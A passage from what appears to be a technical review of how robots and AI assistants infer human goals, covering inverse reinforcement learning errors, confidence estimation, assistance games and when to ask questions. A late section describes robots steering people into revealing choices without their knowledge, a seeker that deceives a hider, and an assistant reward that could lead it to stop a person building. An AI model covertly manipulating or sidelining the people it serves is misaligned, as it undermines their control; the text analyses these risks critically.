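In the worst group, the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list. In one example, the person had only two routes, both poor, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list contained that route and several shorter ones with less lava, so the robot inferred that the person liked long routes through lava. Such reversals were rare. The median regret was zero in every group, but the largest regret in the worst group was almost 25.

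Freedman and colleagues advise designers to list too many options rather than too few. This makes a complete reversal less likely, but it does not solve the peanut problem, where the robot mistakenly includes an option the shopper never noticed.

### Which errors a machine can tolerate

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which errors in the model of the person leave the inferred reward function usable, meaning that it still recommends the right actions. The analysis assumes unlimited data.

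A wrong β does no harm by this standard. If the true β is 0.5 and the machine assumes 1, it will estimate that the operator's preferred corridor saves one minute instead of two, but it will still rank every policy correctly. A model that assumes perfect behaviour tolerates no error, but noisy rationality identifies the best policies for anyone who takes the best action most often and every other action sometimes, even if the exact probabilities do not follow the formula.

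*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when β is wrong, the value that the person's behaviour loses, compared with the behaviour the machine assumes, grows at most with the square of the relative error in β. For a 10% error, the loss is at most 1% of an amount that depends on the task, and for a 50% error, at most 25%. A wrong β can still mislead a machine that has a fixed list of goals and has seen only one turn, as in the earlier example of an operator who announced one destination and then turned towards the other.

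Errors about the discount factor γ, or about where actions lead, are more serious. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a distance between reward functions that is 0 when they rank all policies identically, 1 when they rank them in opposite orders and about 0.5 when they are unrelated. It proves that if γ is wrong by any amount, none of the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5.

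To see why, suppose the machine assumes that γ is 0.90, and a reward function gives 9,000 points for entering the left corridor and takes away 10,000 one step later. At the moment of choice, the later loss counts as 9,000, so the gain and loss cancel, and the function fits the operator's behaviour exactly as well as one without them. But if the operator's real γ is 0.91, the loss counts as 9,100, and the same function makes the left corridor 100 points worse. That would outweigh any difference of a few minutes between the corridors.

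Skalse and Abate also prove that an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred goal. In the simplest case, an operator barely cares which way to go and turns left 50.1% of the time. Someone with the opposite preference would turn left 49.9% of the time, so a tiny error in the observed frequency can reverse the inferred goal. This reversal is a complete failure by their distance measure, because the measure does not account for how much the operator cares.

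Although these results seem to contradict Hong and colleagues, the theorems are compatible because they concern different situations. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, and one bad case is enough to defeat a guarantee. They accept that restricting the reward functions might remove the bad cases, provided that the true one remains. A robot that chooses among a few destinations, each with a simple cost per minute, cannot infer the 9,000-point bonus, so it is closer to the conditions that Hong and colleagues tested. A system that learns an unrestricted reward function from an operator's behaviour has much less protection. Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring the distance between two lists of numbers, which can be small when the reward functions are opposites and large when they are equivalent. They add that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function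 fits best and do not establish how often log-concavity holds.

More data will not correct a wrong model of the person. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes between errors that occur because the software cannot represent the behaviour accurately and errors that occur because people do not choose as the model assumes. In the second case, the method still produces a definite reward function, but it may not be the person's. Skalse and Abate therefore recommend checking inferred reward functions carefully and combining behavioural data with data from other sources.

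Even a correct model of the person may not be enough when the surroundings change. If the right-hand corridor always leads to the valve, an operator who likes that corridor and one who wants the valve behave identically. In a building with the valve on the left, they would turn in different directions. Skalse and Abate show that, under all the standard models, an inferred reward function may lead to the wrong actions after such a change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem to beliefs. It considers AI systems rather than human operators, and examines what a system might do in new conditions when several accounts of its beliefs fit its past behaviour.

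## How a machine can notice that its model of the person is wrong

When an operator looks irrational under every goal the machine has considered, the machine's model may be wrong. Bayes' rule only compares the listed goals with one another, so it does not reveal this by itself. If an action has a probability of 0.02 under one goal and 0.0002 under the other, the first goal gets 99% of the probability, even though the action was unlikely under that goal too. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, steered a simulated robot arm straight to a goal that was not on its list. The probability of one listed goal quickly rose to 1, so a robot that took control in proportion to that probability would have taken over completely.

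The machine can allow for this by adding the hypothesis that its model does not fit. Suppose the operator at the junction can turn left, turn right or reverse. The casualty and the valve are equally likely goals, and reversing wastes nearly four minutes under either, so the model gives it a probability of 0.02. If the model does not fit, the machine has no reason to expect one move more than another, and each has a probability of one in three. If the machine starts with a 10% probability of misfit and the operator reverses, that probability becomes

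(0.1 × 0.333) / (0.1 × 0.333 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.65

A second reversal raises the probability of misfit to 0.97. If the operator turns left instead, which has a probability of 0.49 under the model, the probability of misfit falls to 0.56. These results depend heavily on the starting probability of misfit. If that is 0.01, the first reversal raises it only to 0.14 and the second to 0.74.

Only actions that are unlikely under all the listed goals can trigger this alarm. An operator with an old map who turns right would not trigger it, because the valve goal explains those turns.

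### Estimating β during the task

The machine can also measure how well its model fits by treating β as unknown. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, interpret β as the machine's confidence in its model, whatever the person's actual rationality. Their method keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them after every action:

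new P(β) ∝ P(action | state, goal, β) · P(β)

For example, suppose the machine's model assumes that the operator wants to reach the casualty, that the only choices are left and right, and that β is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 3. The predicted probability of a left turn is then 79%. If the operator turns right, the probability that β is zero rises from 33% to 80%, and the predicted probability of a left turn next time falls to 57%. The assumed goal stays the same, but the prediction becomes less certain. Between observations, the method moves the probabilities of the β values slightly closer together, so that old actions count for less and confidence can recover.

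Fisac and colleagues used this method to fly a small drone around a person on foot. When β is high, the predicted positions form a narrow band leading to the person's goal, and they spread out in all directions as β falls. The drone's planner rejects any point on its route where the probability of a collision is above 1%, after allowing for the largest error the drone could make in following the route. The drone therefore leaves the person more room as the predictions spread. The planner underestimates the total risk of a route because it estimates it from the most dangerous moment alone, so the risk over a whole flight can exceed 1%, although the drone keeps replanning as the person moves.

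The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in simulations with the drone. They compared a version of the drone that estimated β with two that fixed it at 0.05 (little confidence) and 10 (high confidence). When people walked straight to a goal the drone knew about, all three versions performed similarly. When people stepped around a coffee spill unknown to the drone, the version that estimated β generally kept further away from them than the other two and reached its destination sooner. When people walked to two known goals and then to an unlisted one, the version that estimated β kept about the same distance as the others but was several seconds faster. The recorded walkers could not react to the drone, so the trials do not show how people and the drone would have adapted to each other.

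The walkers who avoided the spill were reacting to something missing from the drone's model, and those in the last test had a goal that was not on its list. In both cases, the drone detected only a fall in β. That was enough for it to keep out of the way, but a machine meant to help people needs more information.

### Returning control when no goal fits

Zurek and colleagues apply the same idea to shared control. Their robot estimates a separate β for each listed goal, and apart from a small constant the estimate is

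β = (t × k) / (2 × wasted cost)

Here t is the number of time steps so far and k is the number of dimensions in which the robot can move. The wasted cost is how much the operator's movements have added to the cost of the best route to that goal. The operator's share of control is 1/β, up to a maximum of 1. Over ten steps with one dimension of movement, a wasted cost of 1 gives a β of 5, so the operator has 20% of the control. A wasted cost of 10 gives a β of 0.5, so the operator has all of it. If β is low for every goal, the robot asks for demonstrations and learns a new goal from them.

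Eleven people tested the system by steering a simulated robot arm with a keyboard. When the robot's model included the goal, the system helped as much as a standard method that took more control as the arm approached the likeliest goal. When it did not, participants made significantly smaller errors and pressed fewer keys than with the standard method, which pulled the arm towards the wrong place, but they did no better than without assistance. After five demonstrations of each new task, the system reduced the effort of reaching the new goal, though not the error, and outperformed unassisted control at pouring from a cup.

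Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that an extremely erratic operator pursuing a goal on the robot's list can look like someone pursuing a goal that isn't on it. The robot would then stop helping the person who most needs help.

### Corrections that no represented goal explains

A person can also correct a robot by pushing it. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup, and its reward function includes the cup's height above the table but not its angle. If someone twists the cup upright, the push may also lower the arm a little. A robot that assumes every correction is about a feature in its reward function will infer that the person wants the cup closer to the table.

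Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, test whether the push was an efficient way to produce the change the robot measured. If u is the actual push and u\* is the gentlest push that would have had the same effect on the known features, then

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ sets how much effort matters. Someone who pushes straight down to lower the arm uses little more force than necessary, so β is high. Someone who pushes mostly sideways uses far more force than lowering the arm requires, which suggests that they wanted something else.

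The robot then adjusts the weights in its cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed:

new weights = old weights − α · p · (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

Here α is the learning rate and p is the probability that the known features explain the correction. This is the standard method when p is 1, and the robot learns nothing from the push when p is 0. The researchers told 12 people what to correct, then used their corrections to work out how β relates to p.

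In a further study, 12 participants corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot's model included the relevant feature, the two methods did equally well. When the model lacked that feature, the new method kept the robot significantly closer to the desired behaviour, and participants reported less unintended learning. They did not rate the new method significantly better at understanding or completing the task. A robot that ignores a correction avoids learning something wrong from it, but still does not learn what the person wanted.

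The method can also fail to detect that the model is wrong. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the arm while keeping the cup away from their bodies, a distance the robot did not measure. From one starting position, the robot's confidence was correctly low. From another, some of the paths also happened to avoid a laptop, which was in its model, and the robot wrongly inferred with high confidence that the goal was to avoid the laptop.

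The opposite error occurred when people tried to keep the cup close to the table. Most lowered it gradually, but the best path under the robot's formula dropped to the table at once. The true goal was on the robot's list, but single demonstrations fitted it poorly. The robot reached the right answer when it combined all 12 demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues note that their method cannot distinguish a missing goal from a wrong model of how people choose. They also warn that misfit becomes harder to detect as the range of possible goals grows.

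### Finding the cause of a surprise

Low confidence shows that the model is failing but not which of the possible causes is responsible. Further evidence can separate some of them.

| Cause | Evidence that would support it | What could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Changed goal | Later actions fit another listed goal well | A detour that passes close to that goal |
| Unlisted goal | Actions keep leading to the same place, but fit no listed goal | A repeated error with a single cause |
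| False belief | The operator changes course on hearing the correct fact | An operator who was right but defers to the machine |
| Incapacity | The operator does not reply, and the controls are still or move without a pattern | A busy operator, or one who has chosen to leave the automation in control |
| Knowledge the machine lacks | The operator hears the machine's information and keeps going | A mistaken operator who distrusts the machine |

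A machine can identify some causes by waiting. Once a walker has passed the coffee spill, the path fits the original goal again and the machine's confidence recovers. If the walker is heading for an unlisted goal, confidence stays low. However, a robot in a burning or gas-filled building may not have time to wait.

Recognising goals that were not listed in advance remains difficult. *GRAIL* (2026), a method for recognising goals, assumes a complete list of them and describes this as standard in much of the field. Handling other goals would require additional tools, such as novelty detection. Cameras can reduce the problem when the goal is a visible object. The robot arm in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) looks for possible targets as it moves, and it performed as well as a system given the list of possible goals in advance.

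The machine can distinguish an operator's false belief from superior knowledge by reporting its own information and observing the response. Suppose the operator avoids the left corridor, the two explanations are equally likely, and the robot reports that its map shows the corridor as clear. Assume that a mistaken operator would then turn back 80% of the time, and one who has heard about a collapse 10% of the time. If the operator keeps going, the probability of superior knowledge rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. If the operator turns back, the probability of a false belief rises to 89%. These figures depend on how much the operator trusts the robot, which the robot would also have to estimate.

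The operator's false belief may be about the machine. *MILE* (2025) models people as more likely to intervene when their own action seems much better than what they expect the robot to do. An operator who suddenly takes the controls may therefore have misjudged the robot's next move, and the robot could help test this by showing the operator its plan.

Incapacity can also be partial. *Anticipate, Adapt, Act* (2026) simulates a person who may try to lift an object but lack the strength. The robot learns how often each human action succeeds, starting with ten trials of each of 11 cooking and cleaning tasks. If someone repeatedly fails at one kind of action but manages the rest, a physical limit is a better explanation than a change of goal. This record would help little in recognising a sudden collapse.

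Even when a person demonstrates a task carefully, it can be unclear why their demonstrations vary. If the cup passes close to a laptop in some demonstrations and far from it in others, the person may not care about the laptop or may have been concentrating on something else. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own β to represent how much attention the person paid to it. Their robot compares the variation in each feature with simulated demonstrations that either optimise or ignore that feature. A language model helps it pick out the features likely to matter. The robot then names the doubtful feature and asks for new demonstrations.

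In simulations, this recovered the person's preferences better than asking about random features. In a trial with a real robot arm, 12 people gave demonstrations after the robot named a feature, showed its current behaviour, or asked for a demonstration without explanation. Naming the feature improved the inferred reward function's score by 0.021 on average, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst paths. The other two requests lowered it by 0.016 and 0.018. The differences were significant but small, and the robot always named the right feature, so the trial did not test whether it could find that feature on its own.

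A person can also give a correction that has fewer possible meanings. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) points out that pushing a robot changes many features at once. In its method, the person instead moves an object while the robot's path stays the same, so only the object can explain the correction. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), the person describes the problem in words, and a language model names the missing feature and writes code to measure it.

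### The cost of caution

A machine that often loses confidence in its model of the person stops being useful. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheeled robot that moved among up to five people in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres. The robot's software estimates β and the goal together for each person, and can update its predictions for one person about 125 times a second. With several people in the room, the predictions of where they might go covered most of the free space, and the robot became too cautious.

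The researchers therefore made the software assume that people standing still would not suddenly move fast. They also reset its estimates whenever someone left a goal, so that evidence about the previous destination did not affect the next prediction. The first change gives the robot more room to move because the predictions exclude some sudden movements. Near misses still occurred, which Lu and colleagues attribute to tracking errors and to differences between the model and real behaviour.

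False alarms are also common when a machine makes many observations. Even if the model fits an operator perfectly, the operator will make a move with a probability of 0.02 about once in every 50 actions. If the machine checks twice a second, as Zurek and colleagues' robot did, that is once every 25 seconds on average. Waiting for several unlikely actions before reacting would reduce false alarms but delay the response when the model really is wrong.

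One way to set the threshold is to assign a penalty to each mistake. In *CATWAY* (2026), the operator sets the penalties for carrying out, questioning or refusing an instruction under different conditions, and the robot picks the option with the lowest expected penalty. The same calculation can be used to set when the robot stops helping. If helping with the wrong goal is three times as bad as withdrawing needlessly, the robot should withdraw once the probability of misfit passes 25%. In the junction example, a robot that initially put this probability at 10% would withdraw after one reversal, while one that put it at 1% would wait for the second.

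Withdrawing has its own risks. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) that a robot will typically lose confidence and choose not to act when it sees behaviour that is very unlikely under every goal. This is sensible if the operator has a new goal or better information, but it leaves nobody in control if the operator has fainted over the joystick.

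## Inference when the person and the machine communicate

Inverse reinforcement learning treats the person as acting alone while the machine observes. But operators usually know that the robot is trying to work out what they want, so they can choose actions that make their goal clear. A robot that is unsure of the goal can wait or withdraw, but it can also ask a question or act in a way that prompts the operator to reveal the goal.

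### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formally define what researchers now call an *assistance game*. It consists of

⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of states, and Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and the robot. T gives the probability of each next state once both have acted. Θ is the set of possible goals, and R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward to both players when the goal is θ. P₀ is the probability of each starting state and goal, and γ is the discount factor. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees which goal chance has drawn. They then act step by step, each observing what the other does. The best pair of policies maximises the expected total reward:

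J = E[Σₜ γᵗ · R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)]

The robot's objective is always to earn as much reward for the human as possible. If it learns that someone wants coffee, it has a reason to make coffee for them, but not to get coffee for itself. Uncertainty about what a person wants can also give the robot a reason to let that person switch it off, which theorists study as the off-switch game.

In the earlier *hidden-goal* model by Fern and colleagues, an assistant also helps a person whose goal it can't see. The person is part of the environment in that model, whereas in an assistance game the person is a player who may act differently because the robot is learning.

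Teaching and asking can both increase the reward for both players, because the robot can act better when it knows the goal, though neither is explicitly part of the definition. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a human who makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot that then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and at first the robot considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

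Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. A human who thinks only about their own turn makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this infers that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, worth 1, the robot infers that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1 from the robot's turn. Under the best pair of policies, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

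A demonstration chosen to inform the robot can therefore be more useful than the expert demonstration that inverse reinforcement learning assumes. In simulations with 500 random reward functions on a grid, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared demonstrators who went straight to the highest reward with demonstrators who chose their route to inform the robot. The robot collected significantly more reward after the informative routes. It also learned best when it assumed a moderate amount of noise in the demonstrations, because many reward functions would produce the same perfect behaviour.

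Games in which each player has private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player must reason about everything the other may have seen. In an assistance game, the goal is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of policies reduces to a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a planning problem for a single imaginary coordinator. The coordinator sees what both players see and gives the human a rule for each possible goal, such as "if you want the casualty, turn left". To plan well, it needs only the current state and the robot's current belief about the goal.

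The reduced problem is still hard when there are many states or goals. It also assumes that both players can agree on their policies before the human learns the goal. Designers can program a robot to follow an agreed policy, but they cannot ensure that the operator will do the same.

### A ceiling on literal inference

A robot can read an action *literally*, as what the person would have done alone, or *pragmatically*, as a signal meant for the robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show the difference in a block-building game. The game starts with one block on top of another. The human adds a block, and then the robot adds one. The human wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point.

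Let b be the robot's prior probability for the wide shape. A perfectly rational human acting alone would always start at the side to build the wide shape, and would do so half the time to build the tall one. If the human places a block at the side, a literal robot therefore calculates

P(wide | side) = b / (b + ½ · (1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is an upper limit, because β is already infinite. If b is 0.25, the belief rises only to 0.40, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the human had started on top, the robot would have put its block at the side and still completed the tall shape. Whenever b is below 1/3, the limit is below 1/2, and a human who wants the wide shape cannot prevent the wrong result with any move.

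This kind of ceiling appears whenever every best action for one goal is also a best action for another. It would arise at the junction if only the left corridor led to the casualty but both corridors led equally quickly to the valve. The operator could then head for the casualty only by turning left, and a robot that had strongly expected the valve goal would still rate it as more likely.

The pragmatic robot models a human who knows that a literal robot is watching. It assumes that the literal robot responds with some noise, and works out which move this human would make for each goal. For the tall shape, the human should start with a block on top. This rules out the wide shape, so the literal robot will probably finish correctly, whereas a block at the side would leave both shapes possible. For the wide shape, the side is still the better move. Because each goal has its own opening move,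 the pragmatic robot can infer from a block at the side that the human wants the wide shape. If the human is perfectly rational, the probability it assigns to the wide shape rises to 1 from any prior above zero.

The noise in the imagined robot is essential because, when b is below 1/3, a literal robot that never erred would complete the tall shape whatever the human did. A human who wanted the wide shape would then have no reason to prefer one move to the other.

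For the pragmatic robot to be certain, the human must also never make a mistake. Suppose b is 0.25 and the imagined robot has a β of 1. If the human's β is also 1, a block at the side raises the pragmatic robot's belief to only 0.40. If the human's β is 3, the belief reaches 0.67, which is enough for the robot to build the wide shape.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies in *action-separable* games. In these games, every goal has an action that signals it and no other goal. Signalling must also not reduce the reward, so that the pair can do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. No pair could do better than that, so the policies are optimal. The class excludes the paperclip game, because the human gives up 0.02 in reward to signal, and games in which one action is the best signal for two goals.

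### Whether people act as teachers

Pragmatic inference can go wrong if the person is not signalling. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that it is safer to misread a teacher as someone acting alone than the reverse. If U(human, robot) is the reward the pair earns, then in any game with a shared reward

U(teacher, pragmatic) ≥ U(teacher, literal) ≥ U(alone, literal) ≥ U(alone, pragmatic)

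The outer two inequalities hold because each robot is the best partner for the human it expects. The middle one holds because a teacher chooses actions that do at least as well with a literal robot as acting alone would.

The block game shows what is at stake. With b at 0.25 and no slips, the pair builds the right shape this often:

| Robot | Human acts as if alone | Human signals |
|---|---|---|
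| Literal | 75% | 75% |
| Pragmatic | 62.5% | 100% |

The literal robot always completes the tall shape and is right three times in four. The pragmatic robot fails when a human who wants the tall shape happens to start at the side.

Milli and Dragan also tested the two kinds of inference on demonstrations by 60 people from an earlier experiment. Participants crossed a grid with tiles of three colours, each of which was either safe or deducted two points. Some played only for their own points, while others knew that a learner would watch their route and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. The pragmatic robot, which assumes that people are teaching, made significantly worse inferences about people who played for themselves than the literal robot made about people who were trying to teach. Even for people who were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than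 the pragmatic one, though not significantly. Milli and Dragan suggest that people differ in how much they teach, but letting the robot estimate this for each person did not improve its inferences.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives the person more control, however accurate its model of that person, because it responds more to what the person does. The table supports both sides. The literal robot's 75% is safe, but the human cannot improve it. The pragmatic robot is worse for a stranger but much better for someone who has learned the signals. A trained crew could learn them, so the reply is more convincing for operators than for the general public. However, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only in simulation, and the evidence from real people favours literal inference.

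A human and a robot can also develop signals through repeated play. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first efficient algorithms with a performance guarantee for this setting. In each of T rounds, the human may have a different goal, and the robot sees only the human's action and the reward that follows. The algorithms earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the total reward of the best fixed pair of policies chosen in hindsight, minus a shortfall. The shortfall grows roughly as T^(3/4), so it shrinks towards zero per round.

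If the human and robot start with a shared code that links sequences of human actions to robot policies, the shortfall grows only as about T^(1/2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall per round after 10,000 rounds is then 0.01 instead of 0.1. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a share above 63%, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. The main obstacle to using these results is that the human has to follow an algorithm too.

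### An assistance game with a vast number of goals

Earlier experiments with assistance games involved fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A person builds a house in the video game Minecraft, and an assistant that cannot see the design tries to help. The site has 1,100 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Both players gain a point for each correct change to the house and lose a point for each wrong one.

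PPO, a standard trial-and-error learning method, failed at this. Most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues concluded that the assistant had difficulty using a very noisy reward to learn what the person wanted and how to help at the same time.

AssistanceZero separates these two problems. A neural network uses the history of the game to estimate the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house, and to predict the person's next action. A search program then uses both predictions to simulate possible futures and choose the assistant's move. During training, the network learns to predict the goals and human actions directly from recorded games rather than through the reward.

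The researchers first tested the assistant with a simulated person who imitated recorded players. Working alone, the simulated person placed or broke 200 blocks on average and finished 71% of the house. With AssistanceZero's help, the simulated person placed or broke 158 blocks on average, and together they finished 80% of the house. The assistant built about 27% of the house.

Sixteen people then each built a house under four conditions: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate human helpers, and with an expert human helper. AssistanceZero significantly reduced the number of blocks they had to place or break, compared with building alone. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrongly placed blocks,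 it often removed the other misplaced ones. But participants could see the design while they built, so the study provides little evidence about helping someone with a false belief or a failing memory.

These results depend on the model of the person used in training. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models. Two assumed that people build almost optimally and finished at least 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Assistants trained with these two models performed worst across the range of simulated partners. Models that only imitated recorded players predicted individual actions well but built too slowly. Models that combined imitation with planning matched the speed of real people and produced the best assistants. The recordings covered just 18 games by five players.

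### When to ask

The Minecraft assistant could not speak, but many robots can simply ask. The usual test of whether a question is worth asking is its *value of information*, which *Value of Information* (2026) applies to conversations between people and AI agents:

net value = expected reward after the answer − expected reward of acting now − cost of asking

The agent asks the question with the highest net value, or acts at once if no question has a positive net value. Suppose the robot at the junction gives the casualty goal a probability of 0.7 and the valve goal 0.3. Going to the right place is worth 10 points and going to the wrong place is worth nothing. Acting now has an expected reward of 7, and a reliable answer would raise it to 10. The robot should ask when the penalty for interrupting the operator is less than 3 points.

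This differs from the method of the kitchen robot that combined speech with actions, which asked whatever would reduce its uncertainty most. The junction robot might be very unsure which wall of the corridor the operator likes to follow. Asking would remove that uncertainty, but the answer has no value if the robot can reach the casualty equally well along either wall.

The calculation changes again if the operator can correct the robot afterwards. Suppose a correction subtracts 2 points, so a wrong turn followed by a correction is still worth 8. Acting at once is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4 points, while asking a question, which subtracts 1 point, is worth 9. The robot should turn left and wait to see whether the operator objects. If the operator could not correct a wrong turn, the robot should ask first.

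*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) treats conversation as an assistance game and describes a language-model assistant that asks a question only if asking is worth more than acting. The model proposes several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. It then simulates the user's answer to a possible question, updates the weights and estimates how good its best action would then be. Where users can correct the assistant, it simulates their corrections in the same way.

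On household planning tasks, the assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained on the task, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also scored about six points higher than an assistant that always asked. When users could easily correct its answers to ambiguous questions, it often found no advantage in asking. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask fewer questions the longer they reasoned. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used a language model to play the user in these tests and chose the penalty for each question themselves.

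The burden a question places on a real operator is harder to determine. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites experiments showing that the effect of an interruption depends on its timing, and that people need time to recover from a badly timed one. When several agents share one person, a question from one also takes attention that another may need. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) therefore lets an agent search for the missing information itself, or carry on with other work while it waits for an answer. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), users choose how much effort to put into answering, and the assistant learns to ask within that limit.

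A robot that is unsure of a person's goal can sometimes choose actions that suit several likely goals, instead of asking or guessing. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two ways of helping in a game with locked doors and keys. One robot picks a goal at random, weighted by probability, and pursues it. The other chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals. When the quickest plan for the likeliest goal would put another likely goal out of reach, the second robot chooses an action that keeps both reachable. This method depends on reasonable estimates of each goal's probability. In one problem where the inferred probabilities were wrong, the second robot failed, while the first sometimes helped.

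Pragmatic reasoning is also useful when the machine is sending the messages. In *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), 114 participants did a time-critical task with an assistant that could send only a limited number of alerts. A pragmatic version of the assistant relied on people to infer what its incomplete alerts left out. Participants acted correctly on 85.8% of critical problems with this version and 78.5% with a baseline. They also became better at telling real problems from spurious ones, so they were not just reacting more often. People who knew least about the situation beforehand benefited most, which suggests that brief alerts could help an operator who has lost track of events.

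### Actions that make people reveal their goals

A robot can also learn about a person's goal by setting up a choice that reveals it. The robot in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* steers the person towards states where its predictions for the different goals differ most. In a kitchen, it simulates up to four moves ahead and favours actions that would be useful for many recipes and lead the cook to a revealing choice. For example, it may fetch all the ingredients that a salad and a stew share, then wait to see whether the cook puts the kale in the bowl or the pan.

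In simulations of 30 recipes, which took 18.7 steps on average, this robot and the cook needed 0.7 extra steps. A robot that tried to gain as much information as possible caused 7 extra steps, and one that updated its beliefs without steering the cook caused 11. The information-seeking robot did badly because it committed too early, for instance by fetching an onion when the cook was making a smoothie. In two demonstrations with a real robot, where one of the researchers played the cook, the new method caused one and three extra steps, while the other methods caused seven to ten.

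The same approach works on people who want to keep their plans secret. In a game of hide-and-seek, a robot seeker first shows itself so that the hider takes evasive action. It then moves out of sight, and the hider, who no longer sees a threat, returns to the original route and reveals it. In trials with real robots, one of them steered by a researcher, the seeker caught the hider in 27 time steps on average, compared with 66 when it explored at random and 51 when it simply tried to get closer.

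The seeker succeeds by misleading the hider about whether it is watching. That is fair in hide-and-seek, but an operator might object to similar treatment from a teammate. Operators can decline to answer a question, but they may not notice that a robot has set up a choice to watch them make it. The kitchen robot's formula balances usefulness against information and includes no penalty for steering someone without their knowledge.

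An assistance game offers some protection, because a probe that wastes the operator's time also lowers the robot's reward. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that these games remove an incentive to deceive, since the assistant's score depends on the person's real goal, not their approval. But this protection depends on the reward function. In one variation of Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment, the assistant earned points only for its own blocks, which they warn could lead an assistant to stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself. Similarly, a reward function that ignores the operator's wish not to be manipulated gives the robot no reason to respect that wish.

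Probing also works poorly with error-prone operators. The kitchen and hide-and-seek methods both assume that people act rationally, make no mistakes and never change their goals. Probing sets up choices that let the robot infer a lot from a single action, so a slip at that moment does the most damage. If the cook absent-mindedly drops the kale into the wrong container, the robot will infer the wrong meal with high confidence. When the operator is tired, the robot would do well to confirm its inference before acting on it.

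## Predicting teammates, and what trials with people have found

A machine can correctly infer the operator's goal and still get in the operator's way. Suppose the operator drives one robot at the junction and software drives another. One robot must turn left to reach the casualty and the other must turn right to close the gas valve, but either robot can do either job. If both turn the same way, one job is left undone. The software needs more than the goal to choose its turn, because the right choice depends on what the operator is about to do.

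Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that wrong predictions do more harm in teamwork than in competition. In their example of a competitive game, a machine that assumes its opponent will play perfectly expects 3 points and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, a machine that assumes the same of its partner expects 8 points but gets 1, the lowest score available, when the partner makes a mistake. The competitive machine has already planned for the worst its opponent can do, so mistakes raise its score, while the cooperative machine's plan depends on its partner doing their part.

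### A kitchen where both players know the goal

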